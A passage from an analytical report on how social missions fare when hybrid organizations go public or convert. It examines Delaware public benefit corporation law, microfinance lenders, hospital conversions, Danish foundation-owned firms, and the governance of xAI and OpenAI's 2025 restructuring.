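Bernstein considers several explanations for the decline. Early employees can sell their shares after an offering and leave to start something new. Those who stay own a smaller part of whatever they invent next. Managers may choose safer projects because these are easier to explain to shareholders, and because they could lose their jobs if the share price falls. Only this last explanation is short-termism, in which pressure from investors leads managers to give up long-term value for quicker results.

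Some evidence supports this. In a 2011 draft, Bernstein compared companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, and so had more freedom to resist investors, with companies where two people held the posts. Where one person held both, patent quality fell less and fewer inventors left. This is only suggestive, because companies choose their own board structures, and those that combine the posts may differ in other ways.

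Other evidence weighs against the claim that listed companies are generally short-sighted. Newly listed companies did not patent less. They also bought other companies, whose patents made up almost a third of the buyers' portfolios and were of higher quality than those the buyers produced themselves. Young listed companies in American high-tech industries pay for research almost entirely from cash flow and public share sales, so some of that research might not happen without a stock market. *Going Public* (2015), a marketing study, reports similarly mixed results. After listing, companies bring out more innovations, and more varied ones, but fewer breakthroughs.

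Bernstein cautions that share offerings may still be good for innovation in general, according to Andrews (2013), who summarized the research for Stanford's business school. Inventors who leave often start new companies, and listed companies pay well to acquire start-ups. This is less reassuring for an organization with a social mission. If the people most committed to the mission leave to pursue it elsewhere, society may lose little, but the organization has still drifted from its mission.

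None of these studies measures a social mission. The comparison is reasonable because safety work and free care, like novel research, add to this quarter's costs, while their benefits are distant and hard to show to investors. If shareholders push managers away from ambitious research for that reason, they may push them away from a costly mission too.

A listing also makes a company more open, because it has to report its finances and faces more questions from investors and journalists. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested this openness could be as powerful as the formal protections in a company's charter. It is most likely to help with the parts of a mission that outsiders can measure, just as public reporting may have helped lower hospital death rates.

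### What the law asks of a PBC's directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximize its long-term value for shareholders. They may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and at least one specific public benefit named in the charter. It does not rank or weight the three. Almost any positive effect on people other than shareholders can serve as the benefit, including an artistic, scientific or technological one.

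At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement covering its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts on that progress, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

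Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A $2 million stake is therefore enough in any listed company worth more than $100 million. In a company worth $1 trillion, that is 0.0002 percent of the shares, so thousands of investors could qualify. The public's inability to sue is a more important barrier than this threshold. Under the law, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

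Shareholders who do sue are unlikely to win. The law treats directors as having met the duty if they had no conflict of interest and made an informed decision, unless it was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, so directors of a PBC could hold large stakes while setting prices, as Compartamos's directors did, and still qualify for this protection.

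### When a board can refuse the highest bid

PBC status makes the clearest difference in a takeover. Once the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation decides to sell control, it has to seek the best price reasonably available. Lawyers call this the Revlon duty, after a 1986 case.

Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have broken their duty to shareholders. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered the effect on public debate.

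Suppose a listed company with 100 million shares runs clinics in poor areas and decides to sell itself. One buyer offers $60 a share and plans to close the clinics that lose money. Another offers $52 and will keep them open. An ordinary board would have to accept the $60 offer, but a PBC board may accept the $52 offer, even though its shareholders would receive $800 million less.

The board of an ordinary company that is not being sold can also reject a bid because it expects the company to be worth more in the long run. Public benefit corporation status therefore matters most when directors cannot honestly claim that protecting the mission will also make shareholders richer.

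A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students and was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in a deal that would raise their combined holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. A committee of independent directors looked for alternatives, took outside advice and accepted the offer. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have found a better deal for them.

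Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, he held that directors selling control of a PBC do not have to seek only the best value for shareholders. He did not decide whether courts should review such a sale more strictly than other decisions, because the law's protection for informed, disinterested directors was enough to settle the case.

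The ruling confirms that a PBC board may accept less money, but MPower is a poor example of a board choosing its mission over a higher bid. The shareholders complained only about their own financial interests and did not challenge how the committee had weighed students' interests. The deal also gives two hedge funds control of the company, according to Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit*. With nearly 85 percent of the shares, the funds can normally choose the directors who will balance the interests of shareholders and students.

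The same weakness applies to a hostile bid. A PBC board can reject the offer, but in most companies shareholders who want the money can elect new directors who will accept it.

### Adopting and dropping the status

Delaware used to make PBC status hard to adopt and hard to drop. As late as 2019, the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a company to get approval from two-thirds of its voting shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. The law also gave some objecting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them demand that the company buy their shares at a value set by a court.

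The legislature removed these special rules in 2020. A change of status now generally needs only a simple majority of the voting shares, like most other changes to a charter, so holders of 40 percent can no longer block a company from dropping its public benefit. A company can still set a higher threshold in its charter.

The lower threshold has helped companies move towards a social purpose as well. Veeva Systems, a software company, listed with a conventional structure in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, the year after the threshold fell.

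PBC status is a legal form that changes what directors owe to shareholders. It differs from B Corp certification, a private label that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A company can have either one without the other.

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp when it listed in 2015, but it was not a PBC, and B Lab's rules would have required it to become one to stay certified. In 2017, with investors pressing for better results, Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut jobs, and later that year it gave up its certification. This fits the view that a listing puts pressure on a mission. But the law at the time required a two-thirds vote to become a PBC, which may also have made the commitment harder to keep.

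### The record of listed PBCs

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed or planned to list soon when the law firm Weil wrote about *Drakes Landing* in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. In November 2026, Ortutay named Veeva, the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker among the publicly traded PBCs. Vital Farms, which sells eggs from pasture-raised hens, listed as a PBC in 2020.

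These companies show that a PBC can list and keep its status for several years, but not that the status protected a mission, since a company can leave its charter unchanged while its conduct changes. Most of them also sell products whose social purpose helps attract customers. Shoppers who pay extra for pasture-raised eggs give Vital Farms a commercial reason to keep its hens on pasture, whatever the company's legal form.

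Allbirds, which sold wool sneakers and promoted them as sustainable, listed as a PBC in 2021 and struggled commercially. In June 2026, American Exchange Group (2026) announced that it was acquiring the shoe brand in partnership with WSG Brands. Allbirds renamed itself Smartbird and set out to provide computing infrastructure for AI. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smartbird had doubled its financing to $100 million but had no customers or data centres yet.

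This can't be attributed to the stock market alone, because an unlisted shoe company with weak sales might also have sold its brand. But the case does show a limit of PBC law, which requires directors to balance interests when they make decisions but still allows them to leave the business that gave the company's purpose its meaning.

With so few companies, studies of financial performance can detect only very large effects. If individual companies' yearly returns have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, the average return of 24 PBCs has a standard error of about 10 points. Researchers could then detect a difference from the market in a single year only if it was at least about 20 points. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount a stock. A 5 percent discount would matter a lot to a company raising money, but researchers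 would struggle to detect it in this sample.

Disclosure is also difficult to study because each board chooses its own objectives and standards, so the statements of an insurer and an egg producer have little in common. A company can change its standards from one statement to the next, which makes it hard to follow even one company over time.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with the stated purpose of having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. Nevada's rules looked stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report.

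xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status by May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on CNBC's coverage and state records. The company didn't announce the change, which became widely known only after a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the filings. A year later, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI in court as a public benefit corporation, according to a summary of the CNBC report on Dailymotion. The summary adds that xAI never published an impact report, though it held the status for less than a year and a half, so few could have come due.

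SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the two companies together at $1.25 trillion, and listed that June. xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status two years earlier, while it was still private, so public shareholders cannot have caused the change. A founder with enough votes can end the commitment without any pressure from the stock market.

The merger also took place before the safeguards of a listed company applied. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) cites the columnist Matt Levine, who observed that a listed company merging with another business of its controlling owner would ordinarily use an independent committee, hold a shareholder vote and disclose how its board reached the decision. Nevada law may also make such deals harder to challenge, because shareholders have to allege knowing misconduct and not just unfair terms.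 The safeguards of a listed company protect investors, but they would also have forced xAI's owners to explain the merger in public.

SpaceX's prospectus described the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of Grok, xAI's chatbot, as giving users more flexibility and control. Gadinis (2026) connects these modes to xAI's reliance on advertising, which brings in more money when a chatbot holds people's attention. If he is right, advertising may have shaped Grok more than xAI's legal form did.

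### Can anyone enforce the duty?

Critics object that shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's mission, but the people it is meant to benefit cannot, even though they have a reason to. Shareholders usually lose money when a company spends more on its mission, so they have little reason to sue when it spends too little. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, and doubted that people in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

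Defenders reply that the form exists to give directors discretion. In a 2014 passage that Greco and Guarnera quote, Leo Strine, then a senior Delaware judge, wrote that the law gives a "safe harbor against liability" to boards that balance the interests in good faith. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises company boards, calls the protection substantial but adds that the status is "not a free pass". It advises directors to define the public benefit clearly and record how they considered each interest.

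*Drakes Landing* supports both the defenders' account of the law and the critics' worry. The rule that protects a board when it refuses a rich bidder also protects a board that favours profit, provided its directors are informed and have no conflict of interest. PBC status removes the legal obligation to put shareholders first, but not the financial incentive to do so. A PBC can distribute profits to its owners, so in Glaeser and Shleifer's model they gain as much from lowering quality as the owners of any other for-profit firm.

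Gadinis takes a position between the two. He accepts that a board shielded from the market can protect a company's promises, but argues that the board cannot fulfil them unless someone monitors the company and reports its failures. He writes that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did.

Delaware law lets a company close some of these gaps in its charter. The charter can require an annual public statement, the use of an outside standard or certification, and a larger majority to drop the public benefit. It can also treat a failure to balance the interests as disloyalty or bad faith. Directors could then be personally liable for damages, because Delaware companies may waive that liability for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones.

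## Which features predict that a mission survives?

The best-supported predictor of a mission's survival is how well it fits with making a profit. After conversion, hospitals expanded services that paid well and cut others that lost money. Market power also matters, at least for insurance premiums. The evidence for most other features, including who holds control, consists of correlations or a few cases.

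| Feature | Microfinance | Hospitals | Insurers | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between mission and profit | Small loans cost more per dollar lent, and average loans grew | More surgical intensive care, less emergency spending | Only healthy people gained coverage | Causal estimate, for hospitals |
| Market power | Both sides expected competition to lower interest rates | No direct test | Premiums rose about 10% where the plan was large | Causal estimate of conversion, compared across markets |
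| How easily outsiders can measure the mission | No direct test | Death rates held steady while less visible services shrank | No direct test | Comparison between studies |
| Finances and conduct beforehand | Lenders changed their business years early | Most converters were financially weak | CareFirst left Medicaid while still a nonprofit | Correlation and cases |
| Who holds control | Charities and a public lender controlled Compartamos, but rates stayed high | HealthOne's directors vetoed layoffs, but staffing fell | No direct test | A few cases, and correlations from Denmark |
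| Enforceable conditions | No comparable cases | Buyers mostly kept specific promises | Maryland restricted CareFirst after refusing its sale | A few cases |
| Outside regulation | A cap cut interest rates in Bangladesh, but inspected lenders served fewer women | Medicare's threat to stop paying prompted repairs at Mission | Coverage rose only where insurers could charge sick people more | Correlation, and causal estimates with weak instruments |

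### Profit and visibility

If the profit motive changes a hospital, it should affect some services more than others. Herpfer and colleagues found this pattern in intensive care, where surgical beds increased and less profitable non-surgical beds decreased. A general decline in a struggling hospital would not easily explain the increase in surgical beds.

How well a mission fits with profit can change, because it depends on what others will pay for. In Wichita, for example, both Wesley's owner and nonprofit hospitals expanded rehabilitation while Medicare paid separately for it. A government that wants converted hospitals to keep their psychiatric wards could pay more for psychiatric care, which might work better than asking the buyer to promise to keep them.

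Missions also seem to survive better where outsiders can see the results. Death rates, which Medicare tracks, barely changed in the largest study of conversions, while hospitals cut social workers, whose numbers few patients would think to check. The newly listed companies in Bernstein's study likewise kept up their number of patents, which anyone can count immediately, but the quality of those patents fell, and that takes years to discover.

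However, the effects of visibility and profit are hard to separate. Surgery is profitable and its death rates are easy to track, while social work is neither profitable nor easy to track. Researchers would need to follow services that lose money but have published quality scores. If hospitals maintained the quality of those services after conversion, that would suggest that measurement helps protect them.

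### Market power can help or harm

Dafny compared markets before and after conversion and found that premiums rose where the converting insurer was large. The comparison is good, but it is weaker evidence that the insurer's size caused the difference between markets. Market shares were not assigned at random, so markets with large plans may have differed in other ways, such as having weaker rivals.

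Market power can also fund a mission. An insurer that can charge $500 a month for coverage costing $400 earns a surplus of $1 million a month from 10,000 members. A nonprofit could spend that money on covering people whom other insurers refuse, while an investor-owned company could pay it to shareholders. Compartamos's high interest rates first funded growth and later also funded private gains. The effect of market power therefore depends on who controls the surplus, which a single average for all hybrids would not show.

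### Strong and weak sellers

It is unclear whether a financially strong organization is more likely to keep its mission. A strong seller can refuse a bad offer and insist on better terms. Mission Health was a strong seller, but its board and the buyer still understood their contract differently. A weak seller has less bargaining power but may also have less to lose, because it could close if it doesn't convert. The evidence on weak hospitals is mixed. Joynt's study found no rise in death rates, but Herpfer's found deep cuts.

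An organization's conduct before going public or converting may be more informative, since both microfinance lenders and CareFirst changed course years in advance. But nobody has tested whether organizations that drift from their missions before conversion drift further afterwards. Such a test would be difficult because the early changes could reflect a commercial culture or just preparation for the conversion.

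Marc Labie, a microfinance researcher at the University of Mons, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that lenders often don't think about governance until they are in trouble. He also said that converting lenders focus on the regulator's capital and reporting requirements and give too little attention to the change in culture.

### Hiring, training and boards

The best-known study of that culture, Battilana and Dorado's *Building sustainable hybrid organizations* (2010), compares two Bolivian pioneers, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes. It concludes that a hybrid needs a common identity that balances its social and commercial aims, and that hiring and training are the most important early ways to create one. BancoSol at first hired people with experience in either banking or social work, and the two groups clashed over how to run the bank. Los Andes hired people with little work experience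 and taught them its own way of lending.

The explanation is plausible because loan officers decide every day how much time to spend on very small loans. A loan officer who sees careful lending as the way to help poor people has less reason to choose between the bank's two aims. But a comparison of two banks can't establish that hiring made the difference, since the banks also had different founders and histories. The study is also about whether a hybrid can hold together, not whether it keeps serving the poor, and a bank could build a harmonious staff around lending to shopkeepers instead.

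Bouslah, Li and Mobarek (2023) examined 2,293 microfinance lenders in 116 countries from 2010 to 2018 and found that those with female directors had better social performance, especially in products and services and environmental impact. The link was stronger among nonprofits, which suggests that appointing women may do less for the mission once a lender has become a company. In *Do Female Loan Officers Mitigate Social-Financial Trade-Offs in Microfinance?*, Nyarko, Bennouri and colleagues (2021) studied loan officers at 1,257 lenders in 107 countries. Lenders with better financial results tended to have worse social ones, but this trade-off was weaker where more of the loan officers were women.

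Neither study followed lenders through conversion, and a lender that cares about poor women may be more likely to hire and promote women in the first place. *All in the family* (2023) links founders and their relatives on microfinance boards to weaker social performance, but it has the same limitation. Founders may resist scrutiny, or they may stay longest at lenders that have other problems.

### When a charity keeps control

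Denmark offers the most evidence on lasting control by a nonprofit. Foundations there control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) explains that a founder irrevocably gives the foundation a controlling stake, and that its directors then usually choose their own successors, though the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the board of Carlsberg's foundation. Foundation directors in the study earned about $13,000 a year on average, with no bonus or shares tied to the company's profits. Outside investors can own the remaining shares, but they cannot outvote the foundation.

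Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 of these companies with about 50,000 other Danish firms, using data from 2003 to 2012:

| | Foundation-owned | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Firms alive at age 30 that were gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Owners' equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
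| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The figures for survival beyond 40 years overstate the advantage of foundation ownership. A founder typically hands over a company some 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young appear only among the other firms. The comparison from age 30 removes much of this bias and still shows a large gap. But founders probably give foundations the companies they expect to last, and Thomsen and colleagues accept that a long-term outlook may lead to foundation ownership as well as result from it. Foundation-owned companies closed or merged no less often than family-owned ones once the researchers adjusted for size and profit. A patient private owner may therefore protect a company about as well as a foundation does.

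The evidence that foundation-owned companies have longer horizons is strongest in their financing. They borrowed less, and their managers stayed longer once the researchers adjusted for the number of managers. On the part of the index that covers investment, including research, they did no better than family firms, and among large companies they scored lower. That part is less reliable because many unlisted companies do not report their research spending.

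Foundation control does not seem to make companies less profitable. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied listed companies from more than 40 countries between 2001 and 2020. Those under foundation control earned a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than similar companies. The study doesn't show that foundation control caused the higher returns, because foundations rarely acquire or give up control, which leaves researchers few changes to examine.

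Listed companies with foundation owners, however, earned 3.4 points less than unlisted ones of similar size and industry, and they invested less. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside shareholders push for short-term earnings even when a foundation has voting control. If so, that control does not fully protect a company from stock market pressure. But the gap may also arise because foundations list different kinds of companies from those they keep private.

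Keeping control can also limit growth. *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (Thomsen, 2026), a Danish-language overview of the research, identifies limited access to equity as the main weakness of foundation ownership, because foundations avoid issuing shares that would dilute their control. Some studies find slower sales growth as a result. A hybrid that wants new capital to serve more people may therefore have to choose between growing faster and leaving a charity in charge.

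The foundations themselves fund much of this research. In *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, to the acknowledgements of the survival study. This is a reason to want replications by researchers with other funding, though it does not make the results wrong. The field is also small. Thomsen estimates that it amounts to less than 1 percent of the research on other types of owner.

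### A company can outlive its mission

A Danish foundation's main purpose is often to keep its company going. The charter of the foundation that owns Hempel, a paint maker, puts continuing and developing the business first, and the foundation supports charitable causes only once it has secured that aim. If Hempel survives, its foundation has achieved its main purpose, but that is little evidence of whether control by a charity would keep a lender serving poor borrowers. A microfinance bank could last a century by moving to richer clients. A nonprofit hospital could disappear in a sale while its conversion foundation carried on much of its purpose.

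Most of the Danish companies also had no costly duty to customers that they could drop. They sell goods such as beer and hearing aids, and their charitable contribution comes mainly from grants made by the foundations that own them. According to Thomsen, the largest foundations gave away about 20 billion kroner in 2024, roughly 1 percent of their assets. American private foundations must pay out at least 5 percent.

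Some results come closer to measuring a social mission. Copenhagen Business School's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* reports that listed foundation-owned companies had higher environmental and social ratings than comparable firms from 2003 to 2020, though such ratings can reflect policies and disclosure as well as results. After Denmark reformed parental leave in 2002, leave rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more at foundation-owned companies than at similar family-owned ones. Thomsen describes the reform as a natural experiment. The leave data are better evidence than the ratings because they track what employees did, but they still concern how companies treat their staff rather than whom they serve.

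Denmark's savings banks are a closer parallel to a converted nonprofit. A 1988 law allowed cooperative savings associations to become listed companies. Seventeen did so, each giving its assets to a foundation that set up a bank and sold a minority of the shares to investors. Only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors.

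Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors work harder when they feel like heirs to a successful founder, which these banks did not have. This fits the Danish record but seems to conflict with the finding that founders on microfinance boards are associated with weaker social performance. Both could be true if a founder's legacy inspires later directors but a founder who sits on the board intimidates the other directors. The banks' record is also hard to interpret without comparing them with savings associations that didn't convert, since the crisis hurt banks of every kind.

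How a foundation uses its control of a company may matter as much as having that control. Hansmann and Thomsen scored 110 Danish foundations on features such as whether their boards and offices were separate from their companies', and found that companies whose foundations scored higher were more profitable. If the same people sit on both boards, they have to monitor themselves. The study measured profit, but a charity that shares board members with a company faces the same problem when it wants to check whether the company is neglecting its mission.

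A foundation that controls a company still needs someone to hold it to its purpose. Denmark's regulator can replace foundation directors only for gross violations, and private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement. Compartamos's high interest rates and the Hershey trust's near-sale of its company suggest that such oversight matters.

### Why no one has combined the results

A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, would need a common measure of mission retention. Researchers could convert loan sizes, death rates and insurance premiums to a standard scale, but the average would have no clear meaning, because a lender reaching more women does not make up for a fall in emergency care elsewhere.

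Most studies estimate the overall effect of conversion. To learn whether enforceable conditions help, researchers would need to estimate that effect separately for conversions with and without them, but few have recorded the conditions. The number of independent cases is also smaller than it looks, because the main microfinance studies' samples probably overlap and Anthem dominates Dafny's sample.

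The seven features in the table often occur together. Microfinance lenders with shareholders usually also have a bank supervisor, and hospitals with shareholders usually also belong to a chain. *Governance Mechanisms, Social Performance Disclosure and Performance in Microfinance* (Estapé-Dubreuil and Torreguitart-Mirada, 2015) found that nonprofit lenders had more diverse boards than others and followed some fair practices more closely. If a diverse board and good treatment of clients both come with nonprofit status, a correlation between them does not show that the board causes the good treatment.

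Bundling also makes estimates less precise. Suppose that regulators nearly always impose strict conditions when a charity keeps control, so that the two features have a correlation of 0.9. In a standard regression on both features, the variance of each estimated effect is then

1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3

times what it would be if the features were unrelated. Researchers would need about five times as many conversions to get the same precision. Even the 509 hospital conversions in Herpfer's data would be worth fewer than 100.

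Some features also work against each other. Supervision can limit what borrowers pay, but its cost makes lending to the poor less profitable. Detailed promises are easier to enforce, but they can lead an owner to focus on what the contract lists and neglect the rest. HCA, for example, completed the buildings it had promised at Mission while the state was accusing it of letting cancer care collapse.

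A few cases come close to changing only one feature. In Wagenaar's study, a small group of microfinance charities changed legal type but stayed nonprofit. In Denver, AMI once controlled two hospitals outright, and HealthOne later shared them with Columbia. HealthOne's directors could veto layoffs, which nobody outside AMI could have done in the 1980s, but the way hospitals were paid had also changed a great deal in between.

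Mission Health may provide a better test. HCA bought its six hospitals on the same day and under the same state law, but it made much more detailed promises about the five small ones than about the one in Asheville. If the small hospitals do better at keeping their listed services until the promises expire in 2029, the more detailed wording could be part of the reason. Researchers would have to allow for the differences between a large city hospital and small rural ones, ideally by comparing each with similar hospitals that HCA did not buy.

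## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring keep and change?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors and to block the release of an AI model on safety grounds. It exchanged its claim to all profits above a cap for about a quarter of the shares. The conditions that two state attorneys general placed on the restructuring have no expiry date, unlike most conditions on hospital conversions. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

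### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's articles of incorporation rule out pursuing "the private gain of any person", according to *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's campaign document against the conversion.

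In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn returns only up to a cap, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI once it existed. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after employees and investors objected.

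Investors later pushed for ordinary shares. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more traditional structure without profit caps, according to The Fletcher School. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the whole business. The nonprofit would have held a minority stake and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science.

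Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The deal closed on 28 October 2025. Sherwood News reported that missing a year-end deadline could have cost OpenAI a $20 billion investment from SoftBank. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group PBC.

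Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the abandoned plan and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the company's management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Chooses directors and must approve safety decisions |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
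| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | About 9–19% of the equity, by press reports | 26% of the equity, plus a warrant |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

It is fairer to compare the 2025 restructuring with what the nonprofit already had than with the 2024 plan, which was much worse for the nonprofit but was only a proposal. The nonprofit lost general authority over how the company is run and its special rights over AGI. Microsoft's earlier licence had excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free not to sell it. Fortune (2025) reported that the new deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032.

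### Who owns the shares and who chooses the board

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

These percentages describe cash-flow rights. The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares, which only it holds and which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) warn in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that many investors will be surprised to learn this. Fortune (2026) mistook the percentages for control when it reported that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control".

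The Foundation's ordinary shares have since become a smaller part of a more valuable company. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI put the Foundation's stake after the round at over $180 billion, which is about 21 percent of that valuation.

That dilution slightly weakens the Foundation's control of the board, though it does not affect its power to appoint directors. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, a power that OpenAI's public description of the structure omits. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, it requires 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes when the Foundation owns 26 percent of the shares, 84 percent when it owns 21 percent, and 67 percent if it has sold everything.

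The charter also bars other shareholders from removing more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, so removing the whole board would take at least two years. Because the Foundation would choose every replacement, investors cannot install their own board. They could still remove directors who put the mission first, and that threat might influence some of them.

### What removing the profit cap changed

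Under the old cap, the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the cap, so it received nothing from that claim until investors had received their full returns. Its new shares give it the same percentage of gains, however large they are. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so the table compares the two arrangements by assuming the caps total $1 trillion. It leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier equity stake, the new warrant and later dilution.

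| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With a total cap of *K*, the two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit when owners receive a total of *K* / 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion in this example. The Foundation gains from the exchange if the total is lower and loses if it is higher. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the case the cap was meant for, in which AGI makes OpenAI extraordinarily profitable.

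One clear advantage of the shares is that they are worth something now. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of both boards stresses that the nonprofit has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

Removing the cap also changed investors' incentives. An investor who had reached the old limit had no financial reason to push for more profit, but one who holds ordinary shares benefits from any increase.

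The warrant returns some of the extreme gains to the Foundation. It will give the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. OpenAI says the number of shares depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, which weakens the objection, because reaching the target in year five would bring no more shares than reaching it in year 15. But the Foundation would still lose if caution left the company permanently behind its rivals, and its ordinary shares already give it a stake in fast growth.

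### What the attorneys general required

Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued similar terms the next day. Directors of a PBC normally balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, but under the most unusual term, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not, for example, count expected profit in favour of releasing a model that would endanger the public.

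The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has to approve the company's actions in this area. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The main terms appear in California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed how OpenAI had complied by September:

| Subject | Term | Position in September 2026 |
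|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission | In the charter, but critics question whether directors follow it |
| Safety committee | Can delay or halt a release | Had formally requested two delays |
| Board overlap | Two directors serve only on the Foundation's board within a year | Met on 9 September |
| Support | Company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free | No public sign of staff for oversight |
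| Reporting | Company publishes a report on its mission every year | None published, but the first was not yet due |
| Notice | 21 days' warning before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | No known occasion for it |

The two delays are the best evidence that the Foundation's remaining control has some effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that the company had not resisted them. He said requests for more information had held up other models too. The public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays, so some may predate the restructuring. Unopposed delays are also weak evidence of what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a very profitable product.

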